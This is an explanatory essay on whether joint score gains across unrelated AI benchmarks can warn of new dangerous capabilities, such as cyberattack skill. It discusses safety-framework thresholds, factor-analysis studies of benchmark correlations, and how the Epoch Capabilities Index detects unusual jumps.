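# Do joint gains on unrelated AI benchmarks forecast new dangerous capabilities?

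## What the question asks and what would answer it

Researchers compare AI models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and each new generation of models tends to improve on many unrelated benchmarks at once. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that appeared to score well above the company's earlier trend on a composite index, a single capability number computed from many benchmark scores. Anthropic said it would not release the model generally, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Could someone who knew only about the index have predicted that skill?

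A joint improvement is a rise in scores from one model to the next on several benchmarks that test different skills. A joint jump is a joint improvement clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend. The question is whether a joint jump warns of a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked. Such a warning would be convenient because general benchmarks are cheap and quick to run, unlike good tests of dangerous skills.

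### Benchmarks, training and loss

A benchmark can use almost any task with a checkable answer. Among those in common use, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions and SWE-bench contains real problems from software projects, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Cybench contains 40 "capture the flag" hacking puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

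Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts, so Cybench can no longer register an improvement or separate one top model from another. Researchers call this saturation, and it can completely hide a jump in capability. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, attributes some of the early confusion about the model to saturation. Several of the tests that people first used to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, and the gap between the two models became visible on newer, harder tests.

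Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, since a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this is where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave like helpful assistants.

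Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Take a passage of $N$ tokens that the model did not see in training, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came in position $i$. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and lower is better. Perplexity is $e^L$, so loss is the logarithm of perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens, and a loss of about 1.39.

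Loss is useful because researchers can track it throughout training, before ordinary benchmarks have much to measure, and because it helps them forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. It therefore does not capture the skills a model gains in that stage, including coding, which matters a great deal for cyberattack risk.

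### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

Many impressive skills are harmless. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a skill as dangerous if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. CSIS pictures the path as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a particular actor could cause a particular harm. The rungs are what the actor needs to get there, such as expertise, money, materials and access. A state starts with many rungs in place, while a lone amateur has few. AI can add some rungs, such as an explanation of how uranium enrichment works, but not others, such as the centrifuges.

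The answer depends heavily on whether one measures written knowledge or the ability to carry out the work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, in which AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. So written knowledge can improve a lot without bringing actual harm much closer. CSIS says cyberattack capabilities have advanced fastest because the whole operation takes place on computers and training favours skills whose results are easy to check.

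Several leading developers have published safety frameworks, which set out when they will test for dangerous capabilities and how they will respond to the results. Each framework centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. One typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another, in Anthropic's framework, is the ability to compress two years of AI research progress into one.

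The simplest way for a developer to check whether a model has reached a threshold is to compare its benchmark scores with those of a model already considered safe, which takes days. A more demanding way is to test for a specific skill that experts believe attackers need but lack. Frontier Model Forum estimates that this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. The most realistic tests simulate long stretches of an attack, with and without the model's help, and measure the difference. They take so many resources that running them on every model may not be feasible. A reliable early signal from general benchmarks would therefore be useful, if only for deciding which models should get these tests.

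### Three different claims

People who call joint improvement a warning sign may mean any of the following:

1. General scores and dangerous abilities rise together (the correlation claim).
2. A joint jump comes before a new dangerous ability, with time to act (the lead-time claim).
3. A joint jump adds information beyond the calendar date, the compute used and direct tests of the danger (the added-information claim).

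Compute here means the amount of calculation that went into training the model.

The correlation claim is the easiest to establish, but on its own it is little use as a warning. Economists distinguish leading indicators, which change before the event they forecast, from coincident indicators, which change along with it. Building permits are a leading indicator of construction, because builders apply for permits before they build. Payroll employment is a coincident indicator of the state of the economy. If mathematics scores and hacking skill rise together in the same model, mathematics scores are a coincident indicator of hacking skill, and the dangerous model already exists by the time anyone can calculate the joint gain.

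This need not be fatal, because a signal can be early in more than one sense. It could come before any model has the ability, or only before the developer discovers it, or only before the public gets access to it. Anthropic had early indications during training that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. It was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review before the model's first wide internal use, on 24 February 2026, and it announced the model six weeks later. Six weeks is long enough to run most tests for specific skills, but probably not for the world's software companies to repair their products. A jump in one model that forecast danger in its successor would give more time, and would be a much stronger finding.

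The Frontier Model Forum uses "leading indicators" in a looser sense, to mean quick checks of benchmark scores or perplexity during training that help pick out models for closer study. The Forum concedes in its report that nobody can yet reliably predict how particular benchmark gains will translate into real-world capabilities, but says that large departures from past patterns between model generations can still be informative. This position could be right even if the strong form of the lead-time claim is false.

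The added-information claim is harder again. Almost everything about AI has been rising for years, so almost any two measurements of it will correlate. The world's installed solar capacity has risen alongside hacking scores too, and no one consults it before releasing a model. To state the claim exactly, let $D$ be the event that a new dangerous ability arrives within some fixed period, and $J$ the event that a joint jump has occurred. Let $t$ be the date, $C$ the compute and $T$ the results of direct tests so far. The claim is then

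$$P(D \mid J, t, C, T) > P(D \mid t, C, T)$$

In other words, among models with the same date, compute and direct test results, learning that one made a joint jump should raise the probability of a new danger. The difficulty is mostly with $T$, the direct test results. A developer that can test whether a model breaks into a simulated company network has little need to know how it does at mathematics. General scores are most likely to add information where direct tests don't exist yet, take too long or have saturated.

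Joint improvement is a useful leading indicator only if the lead-time and added-information claims both hold. The signal must arrive before release and add information beyond what the date alone would predict.

### What counts as a new ability

All of this assumes that one can recognise a new dangerous ability, and there are at least three ways of doing it.

One way to identify a new capability is to look for a first success. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives two examples from the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that imitates a small and weakly defended company network. Later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the much harder Zero Energy range in every completed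 run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. First successes are concrete, but AISI has built a series of harder ranges since April, and each one creates an opportunity for another first. With enough ranges, a researcher would find a new ability after almost any joint gain on benchmarks.

Another definition counts only crossed capability thresholds, which makes new abilities rare. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, and said its decision to withhold the model did not stem from its safety framework's requirements. Under this definition, Mythos Preview's joint benchmark gains, the most famous of 2026, look like a false alarm, even though the company thought the model too dangerous to sell.

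The remaining option is to reserve "new" for kinds of tasks that earlier models could not attempt at all. Frontier Model Forum mentions computer use and extended reasoning, and notes that such abilities may need separate assessment even when the model appears less capable on traditional benchmarks. If an ability counts as new only when existing benchmarks don't cover it, those benchmarks will tend to miss it, so the answer is close to a fixed "no".

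The forecast could also be circular. If the first success occurs on a benchmark that feeds into the composite index, the new ability is already part of the joint jump that is supposed to predict it.

The choice of ability matters even within one field. Epoch AI separated finding flaws in software from developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a known flaw. On an index built mostly from exploit tests, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence was much less clear for finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at it and spending on the search had risen sharply. Whether a prediction of "a leap in cyber capabilities" came true could therefore depend on which of the two abilities the forecaster meant.

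Researchers can test empirically whether abilities missing from smaller models appear abruptly in larger ones, as the literature on "emergent abilities" suggests. For the test to be fair, they must choose which of these definitions to use before they look at the results.

### Scoring a warning

Once researchers have defined a joint jump and a new dangerous ability, every model release falls into one of four categories.

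| | New dangerous ability follows | No new dangerous ability follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint jump** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No joint jump** | Miss | Correct silence |

Suppose that 4 of 40 releases bring a new dangerous ability, and that a joint jump on unrelated benchmarks comes before 3 of those 4 and before 6 of the other 36. The signal would then precede three quarters of the dangerous releases, but only 3 of its 9 alarms would be right. Whether that is acceptable depends on what developers do when an alarm occurs. Frontier Model Forum argues that developers may reasonably err towards testing too many models, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. This record might therefore be good enough to prompt extra testing, but it would be a poor basis for halting releases.

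The word "follows" also needs a deadline. Dangerous abilities keep arriving, so if the deadline is two years, nearly every joint jump will count as a hit. Listing famous jumps and the dangers that came after them fills in only the hits box of the table. Finding the misses and the correct silences requires going through little-known releases as well.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

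Researchers who score many models on many benchmarks can test the correlation claim directly, but they usually can't test the lead-time claim because their data don't show which ability came first. A composite index turns "clearly larger than the earlier trend" into a number that others can check, though the number is imprecise. Anthropic estimated that its models' recent rate of improvement was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where its researchers split the series, and it named the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

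Training experiments are the best evidence about causes, because the experimenter can change one ingredient and hold the others constant, but few people can afford to run them on models large enough to be dangerous. Forecasting tests, in which researchers hide one score and try to predict it from the rest, come closest to testing the added-information claim, provided that the researchers compare the result with a forecast from the date or the compute alone. However, they normally predict another benchmark score, which is only indirect evidence about real attacks.

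Loss records are available early, because a laboratory can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. They can also show a sharp trend break, where the rate of improvement changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the research organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. But a loss curve does not show which skills came with the improvement or whether any are dangerous. That evidence has to come from the record of past jumps, which covers real models and real dangers but includes only a handful of cases, most of them chosen by people who already knew the outcomes.

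## Correlation studies: why scores on unrelated tests rise together

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model had the best score on nineteen diverse benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* starts from such tables, which are now common. It is one of several attempts to measure how closely scores on different tests rise and fall together. Most of the methods come from the psychology of intelligence. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability explains the pattern. The AI studies look for the same pattern with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

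### From a table of scores to a general factor

Suppose that five models take three tests, with these invented results:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | History | Average standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 70 | −0.71 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 60 | −0.71 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 65 | −0.71 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 75 | 0.71 |
| E | 50 | 70 | 80 | 1.41 |

The history scores span 20 points and the others span 40, so a plain average would give history too little weight. The researcher therefore standardises the scores first by subtracting the test's average from each score and dividing the result by the test's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Model A scored 20 points below the mathematics average of 30, and the mathematics standard deviation is 14.1, so its standard score is −1.41.

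The next step is to calculate the correlation, $r$, for each pair of tests by multiplying each model's two standard scores and averaging the products over all the models. A correlation of 1 means that the two tests put the models in exactly the same relative positions, and 0 means that a high score on one goes with neither a high nor a low score on the other. Here all three pairs happen to correlate at 0.7.

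Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most across models, called the first component. Because these three tests all correlate equally, their weights are equal, and the first component amounts to the average in the last column. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variation while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no variation remains.

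How much of the variation does the first component hold? Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so $k$ tests have a total variance of $k$. The variance of their sum is $k$ plus $k(k-1)r$, one $r$ for every ordered pair of tests. The squares of the weights have to add up to one, which makes each weight $1/\sqrt{k}$ and divides that variance by $k$. The first component's variance is therefore $1 + (k-1)r$, and its share of the total is

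$$\frac{1 + (k-1)r}{k}$$

The first component explains 80% of the variance for the three invented tests and about 75% for 15 tests that all correlate at 0.73. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, it explains at least as much as it would if every pair correlated at their average, $r$. So "one component explains 75% of the variance" largely restates "the tests correlate at 0.73", though it sounds more impressive.

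Even 80% leaves a lot unexplained. Models A, B and C have identical general scores, but A is the worst of the three at mathematics and the best at history. Someone who knew only the general score would predict −0.71 for A on every test. The gaps between actual and predicted scores are called residuals, and a dangerous ability could easily show up as one of them.

Factor analysis starts from the same table but adds an assumption about where the scores come from. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes its purpose as separating the variance that tests share from the variance peculiar to each. With one factor, the standard score of model $i$ on test $j$ is

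$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

where $f_i$ is the model's unobserved level on the factor, $\lambda_j$ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including luck. If the tests have nothing in common except the factor, the correlation between two of them is the product of their loadings. In the invented table each loading must then be $\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.84, and the factor accounts for 70% of the variance. The component held 80% because it also absorbs some of what is peculiar to each test. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not quite comparable, though people compare them all the time.

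Such a dimension is called a general factor when it accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. To decide how many factors are real, researchers often use parallel analysis, which compares the components of the actual data with those of random data of the same shape. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, repeatedly shuffled the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component held 90% of the variance in the unshuffled scores, but it held more than about 41% in only one shuffle out of 20. The second component of the unshuffled scores held 7%, well within the range expected by chance.

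### What the studies found

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Their factor analysis produced three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). The language-modelling tasks measured how well a model predicts text, which is close to what pretraining loss measures. The correlation between the language-modelling and reasoning factors was only 0.22, with a 95% interval that included zero.

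Twenty-nine models are very few for this kind of analysis. The fit was also poor. One standard fit index was 0.70, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives 0.90 as the usual minimum. Burnell's group repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and found much the same three groups of tasks. The three factors are therefore probably not just noise, although they might not appear in another set of models.

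Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied far more models. They downloaded results for 3,862 from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. All correlations among the 12 tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 typically found among human mental tests. The data fitted a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance, plus a weaker factor shared by the knowledge and reading tests. The statistical model the psychologists had expected to fit, with four separate abilities underneath a general one, failed.

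Their tests were not very diverse, as they acknowledge. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, and none tested spatial ability. Some of the correlations are also odd. A group of questions on computer security, marketing and miscellaneous facts correlated at 0.95 with European history, while two short tests that both drew on elementary mathematics correlated at only 0.35, the lowest figure in the table. Models evidently do not always perform alike on tests that people would call related.

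Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks by rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Benchmarks on different subjects therefore tend to correlate only slightly less than benchmarks on the same subject, at least among the subjects that people commonly test.

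More recent studies have found much the same. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and filled in the missing scores. All 133 benchmarks, including a test of cyberattack skills called CyberGym, loaded on the first component in the same direction.

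But fewer than a quarter of the cells in that table held an actual score. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos analyzed only complete blocks, with no missing scores, the first component explained between 78% and 90% of the variance, and the first two together explained over 90%. These blocks were small. One had 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another had 13 benchmarks but only six models.

The general factor plays a smaller role in Epoch AI's component analysis, which used the data behind its 39-benchmark composite index. The first component accounted for about half the variance, well short of the 75% that the formula gives for tests correlating at 0.73. But the two datasets differ. Epoch AI kept only benchmarks created since 2023, which leaves less room for differences between very old and very new models, and it had to estimate many missing scores.

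The second component was barely larger than random data would produce, but its weights had a recognisable pattern. The largest positive weights were on agentic tests, in which the model operates a computer or carries out a long job, and the largest negative weights were on vision tests and the hardest mathematics. On this component, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness", the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

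### Why the studies count different numbers of factors

Studies disagree on whether models have one, two or three underlying abilities, partly because they use different rules for counting them. Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis indicated a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted the data badly, so they added a second. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components were larger than random data would give. That result could fairly be described as either one general ability or three abilities.

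The factors a study finds also depend on which models it includes. Burnell and colleagues studied models with 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), only some of which were trained to follow instructions. That training was associated with better reasoning and worse text prediction, which helps explain why the two emerged as separate factors. If every model had received the same training, this contrast would disappear, and the study might have found one fewer factor.

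Using narrow tests and few models raises the share of variance that the first component explains. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that this component explains 95% of the variance in 10 models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. This suggests that scores on different hacking tests correlate closely with one another, but it doesn't show whether they also correlate with scores on chemistry tests.

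The ADeLe Team, who prefer to define abilities in advance, point to a deeper problem with factor analysis, which can only detect abilities that differ between models. If every model in the sample has an ability, or none does, that ability produces no factor. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) expresses this mathematically by treating the number of significant components as a lower bound on the number of abilities, because some abilities go untested and others hardly vary between the models.

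An ability that no model yet has contributes nothing to the correlation table, which limits the table's use in forecasting new dangers. The table can show that existing hacking skill follows the general factor, but not that the next kind of hacking skill will. Extending the pattern to an ability that has not appeared yet requires an argument about why the pattern exists.

Kearns suspects that scores on unrelated tests rise together largely because of model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so if an analysis leaves size out, its effect may look like general ability. When Kearns included size in the statistical model, using data from the same leaderboard that Ilić and Gignac had used, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. But size can't explain everything. Among the models Ilić and Gignac studied, the correlation between the number of parameters and the general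 factor was 0.54, so a linear relationship explains only about 30% of the variation in the factor. Some of the rest may reflect how long each model was trained and on what data.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer studied whether the general factor changes as the technology changes, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and grouped into periods by how developers were building them. On a core set of five benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% for models from April to September 2024. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, it fell to 64% after September 2024, when "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear.

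Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked when every laboratory was following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and declined as they began to specialise. This is plausible, but the samples are tiny. The 92% and 77% figures each rest on seven models, and the 64% rests on four, too few for parallel analysis. Saturation could also cause a decline, because the small remaining differences between leading models are mostly noise and correlate weakly with anything. Haznitrama's 75% and Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 78% to 90% both come from data that include newer models, and show no sign that the general factor has gone away.

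Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides specialisation. With the first component removed from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten pairs of tests correlated negatively, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer reads this as evidence that gains in one skill come at the expense of another, but most of the negative correlation follows from how the residuals are calculated. When the tests have nearly equal weights, as they did here, each model's residuals must add up to about zero, as model A's do in the invented table (−0.71, 0 and 0.71). With five tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, whether or not any skill trades off against another.

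Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), as did grade-school arithmetic with short programming problems (0.53). So there seem to be smaller groups of skills under the general one, even if they don't really compete with each other.

### One ability or many purchases

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which a model that improves at mathematics also improves at writing software. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and when they succeed, the model gets better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers with enough money pay to improve them all.

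There are precedents for both narrow and general AI systems. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict fairly unfiltered text from the web and overtook specialised systems on one language task after another.

The two worlds produce nearly the same benchmark table, but they differ in what happens to an ability that nobody trained for. In the deep world, it should rise with everything else, so a joint jump would be a reason to expect dangerous abilities that the developer never aimed at. In the contingent world, it should stay where it was. A joint jump would mean that the developer had trained for many abilities at once, and a new danger would appear only if the developer had trained for that ability or a closely related one. Forecasters in that world would learn more about dangers from the training data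 than from the scores.

Hacking is a bad test case because it overlaps with coding, in which developers invest heavily. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one. If hacking ability rises with general scores, the cause could be either a general improvement or the investment in coding. The ability to give practical help with growing a virus would distinguish these explanations better, since fewer customers pay for anything like it, although developers do train models on biology.

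Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and did not invest similarly in advanced mathematics, where its models were not exceptional. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence and gives more weight to how much developers spend on specialised training tasks for particular industries. Developers would have less reason to buy data for each industry if one general ability carried over. But this spending is also inconclusive, because the specialised training might itself carry over well to other tasks.

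As a test, Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures an unusual skill, making sure that no model has trained on it, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models trained on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Benchmarks on which the leading models do badly also tend to attract attention, and this selection effect could make unusual skills look more independent of the general factor than they are.

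Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to running this test. They adapted three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern, searching boxes for hidden tokens without needless rechecking, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without notice. Few developers have an obvious commercial reason to train for these. Across ten models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, much as the deep explanation predicts. But when the pattern-completion puzzles were presented as images, scores on them correlated at only 0.09 with the general average.

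With only ten models, an observed correlation of 0.86 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97. The tests are also decades old, so the models' training data probably included a good deal about them. Still, the split between text and image results is hard to reconcile with a pure version of either explanation.

An intermediate position is nearly as old as Spearman's. As Krakauer recounts, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor can arise without a general ability. If each test draws on a large sample of small skills, and the samples overlap, the scores will correlate. Applied to AI, this would mean that training on one task improves another to the extent that the two share skills, such as reading instructions carefully or noticing one's own mistakes. A dangerous ability that was never trained directly would then improve along with the general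 scores, but only until it needed a skill that no other task had supplied.

This seems to fit the evidence better than either extreme, but correlations alone can't confirm it. A more decisive experiment would be to train a model on one skill, leave another out, and measure both. Ordinary pretraining complicates that comparison, because a model trained on most of the web gets a little training in almost every skill.

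### Levels and jumps

All the correlations so far are between score levels, meaning that models with high scores on one test also have high scores on another. But a joint jump warns of a dangerous ability only if unusually large gains on one set of tests go with unusually large gains in that ability, which correlated levels don't guarantee.

In this invented case, mathematics and hacking scores both start at 10 and rise every year by either 2 or 18 points. In the last column, a large gain in mathematics counts as an alarm for a large gain in hacking in the same year.

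| Year | Mathematics | Gain | Hacking | Gain | Result of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | 10 | | |
| 1 | 28 | 18 | 28 | 18 | Hit |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 46 | 18 | Miss |
| 3 | 48 | 18 | 48 | 2 | False alarm |
| 4 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 2 | Correct silence |

The levels of the mathematics and hacking scores correlate at 0.91, higher than most of the correlations from real benchmarks, but their yearly gains correlate at exactly zero. Hacking made a large gain in one of the two years when mathematics did and in one of the two years when mathematics didn't, so a large gain in mathematics doesn't help predict one in hacking.

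Longer series make this worse. Two scores can have steady upward trends and independent yearly surprises. The variance from the trends then grows with the square of the number of years, while the variance from the accumulated surprises grows only in proportion to the number of years. Given enough years, the levels of the two scores will correlate almost perfectly even though the surprises are unrelated.

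Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations, because models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test. Its data on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks models can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and the newer model would be expected to score higher on almost any benchmark.

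Krakauer provides the best available check on whether release date alone explains the correlation between scores. For each of five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. The distances still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90% before the adjustment for date. Release date therefore explains only part of the correlation, and a model that scores above the trend for its date in mathematics usually does so in science and coding too.

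This lends some support to the idea of a joint jump, but it doesn't show that jumps coincide. The 19 models include both the leading models of their day and weaker ones, such as Llama 2 70B Chat, which was released months after GPT-4. Because a weak model falls below the line on every test and a leading one rises above it, the correlation would be strong even if no developer's successive models ever jumped on several tests at once. Testing for joint jumps requires comparing each leading model with its predecessor, which none of these studies does systematically. Progress on benchmarks also tends to follow an S-shaped curve, so subtracting a straight line leaves some of the shared trend in the scores.

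Burnell's results include two suggestive comparisons between OpenAI's GPT-3 models and their later InstructGPT versions. GPT-3 davinci and InstructGPT davinci-003 are both listed at 175 billion parameters. The reasoning score rose from −0.02 to 3.58, a very large increase given that most models score within about one point of zero. Comprehension rose by only 0.52 and language modelling by 0.34. For the much smaller ada models, the InstructGPT version was no better at reasoning (−0.54 against −0.57) and far worse at language modelling, which fell from −0.51 to −4.00. These are old models, and two pairs prove little, but they show that abilities whose levels are positively correlated can change by very different amounts between versions, or even in opposite directions.

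When nearly every benchmark loads on the general factor in the same direction, a new leading model will normally beat its predecessor on many unrelated tests. Gemini 3's nineteen top scores were therefore close to what anyone should have expected, and only an unusually large joint improvement can serve as a warning. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 40 releases of which 4 brought a new danger, a developer treated any joint improvement as an alarm. If all 40 models improved on several unrelated tests, the alarm would catch all 4 dangers but also give 36 false alarms, which is no better than testing every model without looking at the scores.

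## Composite indices: how an unusual joint jump is detected

To tell whether a joint improvement is unusually large, a researcher has to measure it and know what size to expect. Plain averages are poorly suited to this because they depend on which benchmarks are included. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting scored 78% on mock papers for an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark. The two scores average 48.5%, so a developer could raise the model's average by almost 30 points by leaving out FrontierMath. Models from different years are also rarely tested on the same benchmarks, because nearly every 2022 model would have scored zero on a benchmark hard enough to separate 2026 models.

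The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together. Epoch AI computes it from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind.

### From scores to a capability estimate

Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a steepness $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

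$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the steepness determines how fast scores climb around that point. In much the same way, the difference between two players' chess ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

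Capability, difficulty and steepness can't be observed directly, so a program estimates them from the scores. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible pairs. The method can still work because the benchmarks have models in common. If models X and Y took one benchmark, and Y and Z took another, the program can compare X with Z through Y.

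The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models are 0.84 apart in the paper's original units, so one original unit equals about 24 ECI points.

Suppose that the trend leads everyone to expect a new model with a capability of 2.0 in the original units, and that it takes three invented benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Steepness | Predicted score | Actual scores, case 1 | Actual scores, case 2 |
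|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 2 | 73% | 80% | 73% |
| B | 2.0 | 4 | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| C | 2.5 | 3 | 18% | 29% | 18% |
| **Capability estimate** | | | **2.0** | **2.2** | **2.13** |

For benchmark A, the formula gives $\sigma(2 \times 0.5) = \sigma(1)$, or 73%. In case 1, the model scores higher than predicted on all three benchmarks. If the benchmarks' difficulty and steepness stay fixed, the capability that best fits the new scores is 2.2. The extra 0.2 is nearly 5 ECI points. In the paper's data, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, so this model is more than four months ahead of that trend.

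In case 2 the model does better than expected only on benchmark B, but its estimate still rises to 2.13, about two thirds of the way, because B is steep and its difficulty exactly matches the model's capability. B's score therefore carries the most information about capability. Three benchmarks is an extreme example, but the average model in the real dataset had only about seven scores, and Epoch AI's minimum for the index is four. A jump in the index is therefore not always a joint jump. Telling the cases apart requires looking at the residuals after the new estimate. They are all about zero in case 1, while in case 2 the model is still 6 points above its prediction on B and is now 5 points below on A and 7 below on C.

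Claudiness also shows up in the real residuals. Claude models tended to beat their predictions on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and to fall short on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to beat their predictions on GeoBench. The predictions otherwise fit fairly well, explaining an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

### How precisely one can measure a single jump

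Benchmark scores stop being informative near the ends of the S-curve. Going from 98% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 67% on the same benchmark, but the one-point gain could come from a single mistake in the answer key. The fitting procedure gives scores near the ceiling little influence, so the estimate for a new leading model depends on the few benchmarks that the model neither fails nor nearly completes.

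Epoch AI's published scores show this uncertainty. GPT-5.1 has a 90% interval of 148.6 to 150.8, while Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has one of 159.3 to 165.8. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150 and uncertainty grows with distance from a fixed point. Still, the wider interval covers more than five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year.

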